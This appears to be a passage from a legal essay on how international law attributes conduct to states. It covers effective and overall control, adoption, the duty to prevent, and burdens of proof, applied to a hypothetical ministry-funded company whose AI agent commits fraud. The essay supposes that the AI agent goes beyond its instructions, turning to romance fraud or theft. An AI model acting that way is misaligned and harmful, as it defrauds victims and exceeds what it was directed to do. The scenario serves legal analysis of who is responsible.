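**Article 11** covers acts that a state adopts as its own afterwards. In 1979 students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to continue it, and the International Court of Justice held that this made it an act of the state. Praising an act is not enough to adopt it, and a state that wants to deny its role will avoid adopting the act.

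In its commentary on Article 8, the commission presumes that state-owned companies are separate from the state, even if the state founded them and owns every share. Their conduct becomes the state's if they exercise governmental powers, or if the state uses its ownership or control to achieve a particular result. A company register listing the ministry as owner would therefore be useful evidence, but somebody would still have to prove what the ministry did with the company.

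Investment tribunals, which hear foreign investors' claims against states, often consider ownership, financing and influence over management. Lexology reports that the tribunal in *Bayindir v Pakistan* suggested that these disputes may require a different level of control from cases about armed force. Later tribunals have echoed the idea, though at least one of them, in *Oschadbank v Russia*, decided its case without using a lower threshold.

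### Effective control

The main test of control comes from Nicaragua's case against the United States, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support did not make the United States responsible for everything the contras did. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed abuses.

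The United States was responsible, however, for mines laid in Nicaraguan ports, because the people who laid them were paid by an American government agency or acted on its instructions. It was also responsible for its own decision to support the rebels.

The International Court of Justice, in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007), applied the same test to the massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men in July 1995. Serbia, then part of Yugoslavia, had given those forces considerable military and financial support and paid some of their officers' salaries. The court found this insufficient because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia gave instructions or exercised effective control for each operation in which the violations occurred.

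The law can also hold a state responsible for a group by treating the group as if it were a state organ. According to the International Court of Justice, the group must be completely dependent on the state and merely its instrument. The Bosnian Serb army failed this test because it had some real autonomy. A small front company might come closer to meeting it. If the ministry supplied all the company's money, chose its staff and approved every decision, the company would have less independence than almost any army. Its lack of other business would strengthen the case against the ministry, because a thriving company with other customers would be harder to describe as a mere instrument.

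### Overall control

The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in its 1999 appeal judgment on Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb convicted of crimes against civilians. It asked whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces. A state has overall control of an organised armed group if it finances or equips the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military activity. The state does not have to order each operation. For individuals and unorganised groups, the tribunal still required specific instructions or the state's approval afterwards.

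The judges in Tadić's case needed to know whether the war in Bosnia was international, because this affected which rules of war applied. In 2007 the International Court of Justice accepted that the overall control test might be suitable for answering that question. But it refused to use the test to decide state responsibility, because a state could then be responsible for acts too loosely connected with its own conduct.

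The choice between the tests matters most when the ministry runs a campaign without choosing each victim:

| What investigators can prove | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry owns and funds the company | Not enough | Not enough |
| It also plans the campaign and supervises the results, but staff choose the victims | Doubtful | Probably enough, if the company counts as an organised group |
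| It told staff to defraud this victim | Responsible because of the instruction | Responsible because of the instruction |
| It asked for market research, but the staff used the AI agent for fraud | Probably not responsible | Possibly responsible, if it already had overall control |

Even the second row may make attribution look easier for investigators than it is, because the tribunal developed its test for armed groups, and a trading company with a few employees is very different from an armed group.

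In a real case, investigators would need more than the ministry's bank transfers. They would look for messages from an official to the company's staff, a list of targets, reports on the money coming in, or proof that the ministry approved the next stage. The project officers at CIA headquarters who controlled the agency's companies would have left some evidence of this kind, but in CIA files. A vendor's logs could show what the trading company's staff told the AI agent, but not what the ministry told the staff.

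AI agents make one part of the proof easier, because 1,000 copies of an agent may share a single set of standing instructions, while an army may fight hundreds of battles under different commanders. If the ministry wrote or approved the agents' instructions, investigators would have evidence of what it instructed in all 1,000 conversations.

### When the AI agent goes further than its instructions

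The ministry might admit funding the company but deny asking for fraud. The commission's commentary on Article 8 says that a state which gives lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that people will carry them out unlawfully. If someone acting under a state's direction exceeds their instructions, the state's responsibility depends on whether the wrongful act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it.

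Suppose the ministry told the company to raise as much foreign money as possible, by any means, and the AI agent turned to romance fraud. The fraud would be fairly easy to call incidental to the mission. If the ministry had asked for a report on shipping prices and the agent stole from a bank, the theft would clearly go beyond the mission. In cases between these extremes, the wording of the prompt would matter a great deal, and a careful ministry could make it sound innocent.

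If the AI agent is a tool, as it is under the Restatement, it may be better compared to a missile. A soldier who fires a missile at the wrong building is still responsible for the strike. Under this approach, a ministry that ran the AI agent itself could not escape responsibility by showing that the software had exceeded its instructions. International courts have not yet had to decide how the rules apply to an AI agent that behaves unexpectedly.

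A state is responsible for an act only if the act is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation. States disagree about which online operations do. France holds that a cyber operation can violate another country's sovereignty even if it causes no physical damage, while Britain does not accept a separate rule on sovereignty for cyber operations. Even with proof that the ministry directed the fraud, it might be unclear what international law the ministry had broken.

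### What a court needs in order to be convinced

The International Court of Justice requires "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, and it applies the same standard to attributing the acts to the state. A single fraud would not be that serious, so a court could accept somewhat weaker evidence, but no rule specifies exactly how much weaker.

In the Srebrenica case, Serbia refused to produce unedited copies of some documents, and the court turned down Bosnia's requests for them. The court noted Bosnia's suggestion that it could draw its own conclusions from the refusal, but did not find that Serbia had directed the massacre. The British judges were much more willing to infer that Michael Prest was hiding something.

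International law does allow some use of inference. In a 1949 case about British warships that had hit mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because a victim state often cannot collect evidence inside another country. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines, without having to establish who had laid them. It also held that Albania's control of its territory did not by itself make Albania responsible or shift the burden of proof.

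A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent a wrong. The court did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia, but it found that Serbia had broken its separate duty to prevent genocide. Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serbs, could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk and did nothing. Proving this required much less evidence than proving control. But the court awarded no financial compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that action by Serbia would have stopped the killings.

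The duty to prevent genocide comes from a treaty, but the case about the Albanian mines relied on a more general duty of states not to knowingly let others use their territory to harm another state. If a government failed to act on evidence from foreign police that a trading company on its territory was running a fraud, the foreign state might have a case against it without proving who controlled the company. States still disagree about how far this duty applies online.

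### Presuming that the state was in control

Some lawyers want the suspected state to bear more of the burden of proof. Peter Margulies, an American law professor, argued in 2013 that a state which funds and equips a private group involved in a cyberattack should have to show that it was not responsible. Under this rule, the victim's government in the invented chain would prove that the ministry paid for the company and its AI agent, and the ministry would then have to show that somebody else had ordered the fraud.

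The best reason for such a presumption is that the ministry has the evidence. It knows why it paid the company and what its officials told the staff, whereas an outsider may need a defector to find out. Under the present rules, a state that communicates by telephone and keeps no notes may be less likely to be held responsible than one that keeps records. A presumption would reduce that advantage.

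EU product law already shifts the burden in a limited way. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The defendant can then try to disprove this. But a manufacturer has chosen to put its product on the market and normally knows how it works, whereas a ministry wrongly suspected of directing a company may have no records to produce because it never gave the alleged orders.

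A ministry might also have a legitimate reason to keep its records secret. To prove that a payment to a company was for translation, the ministry might have to reveal which documents the company translated. A court could inspect them privately, as courts sometimes do with commercial secrets, but few governments would give secret files to judges in a rival country.

The number of false accusations depends on how often a state that funds a company also orders its fraud. Suppose investigators find 100 state-funded companies whose AI agents have committed fraud, and the state ordered the fraud in 20 of these cases. A presumption would initially blame the state in all 100. Even if governments disproved three-quarters of the 80 false accusations, 20 would remain alongside at most 20 correct ones, so the state would be innocent in at least half of the remaining cases.

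Someone could also deliberately get a state falsely accused. A fraudster who knew that funding triggered the presumption could win a small government contract before starting the fraud, or buy model access through a state-owned reseller. A rival intelligence service could do the same to damage the state. Even without deception, the presumption could lead to a state being blamed for harm that nobody had ordered, like the break-in at Hugging Face.

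The harm from a mistaken presumption depends on what the presumption allows. If it only requires a company to open its accounts to a judge, an innocent company loses some time and privacy. International law also lets an injured state take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the responsible state stop. The commission warns in its commentary that a state does this at its own risk. If it blames the wrong government, its countermeasures are unlawful, and that government may be entitled to respond.
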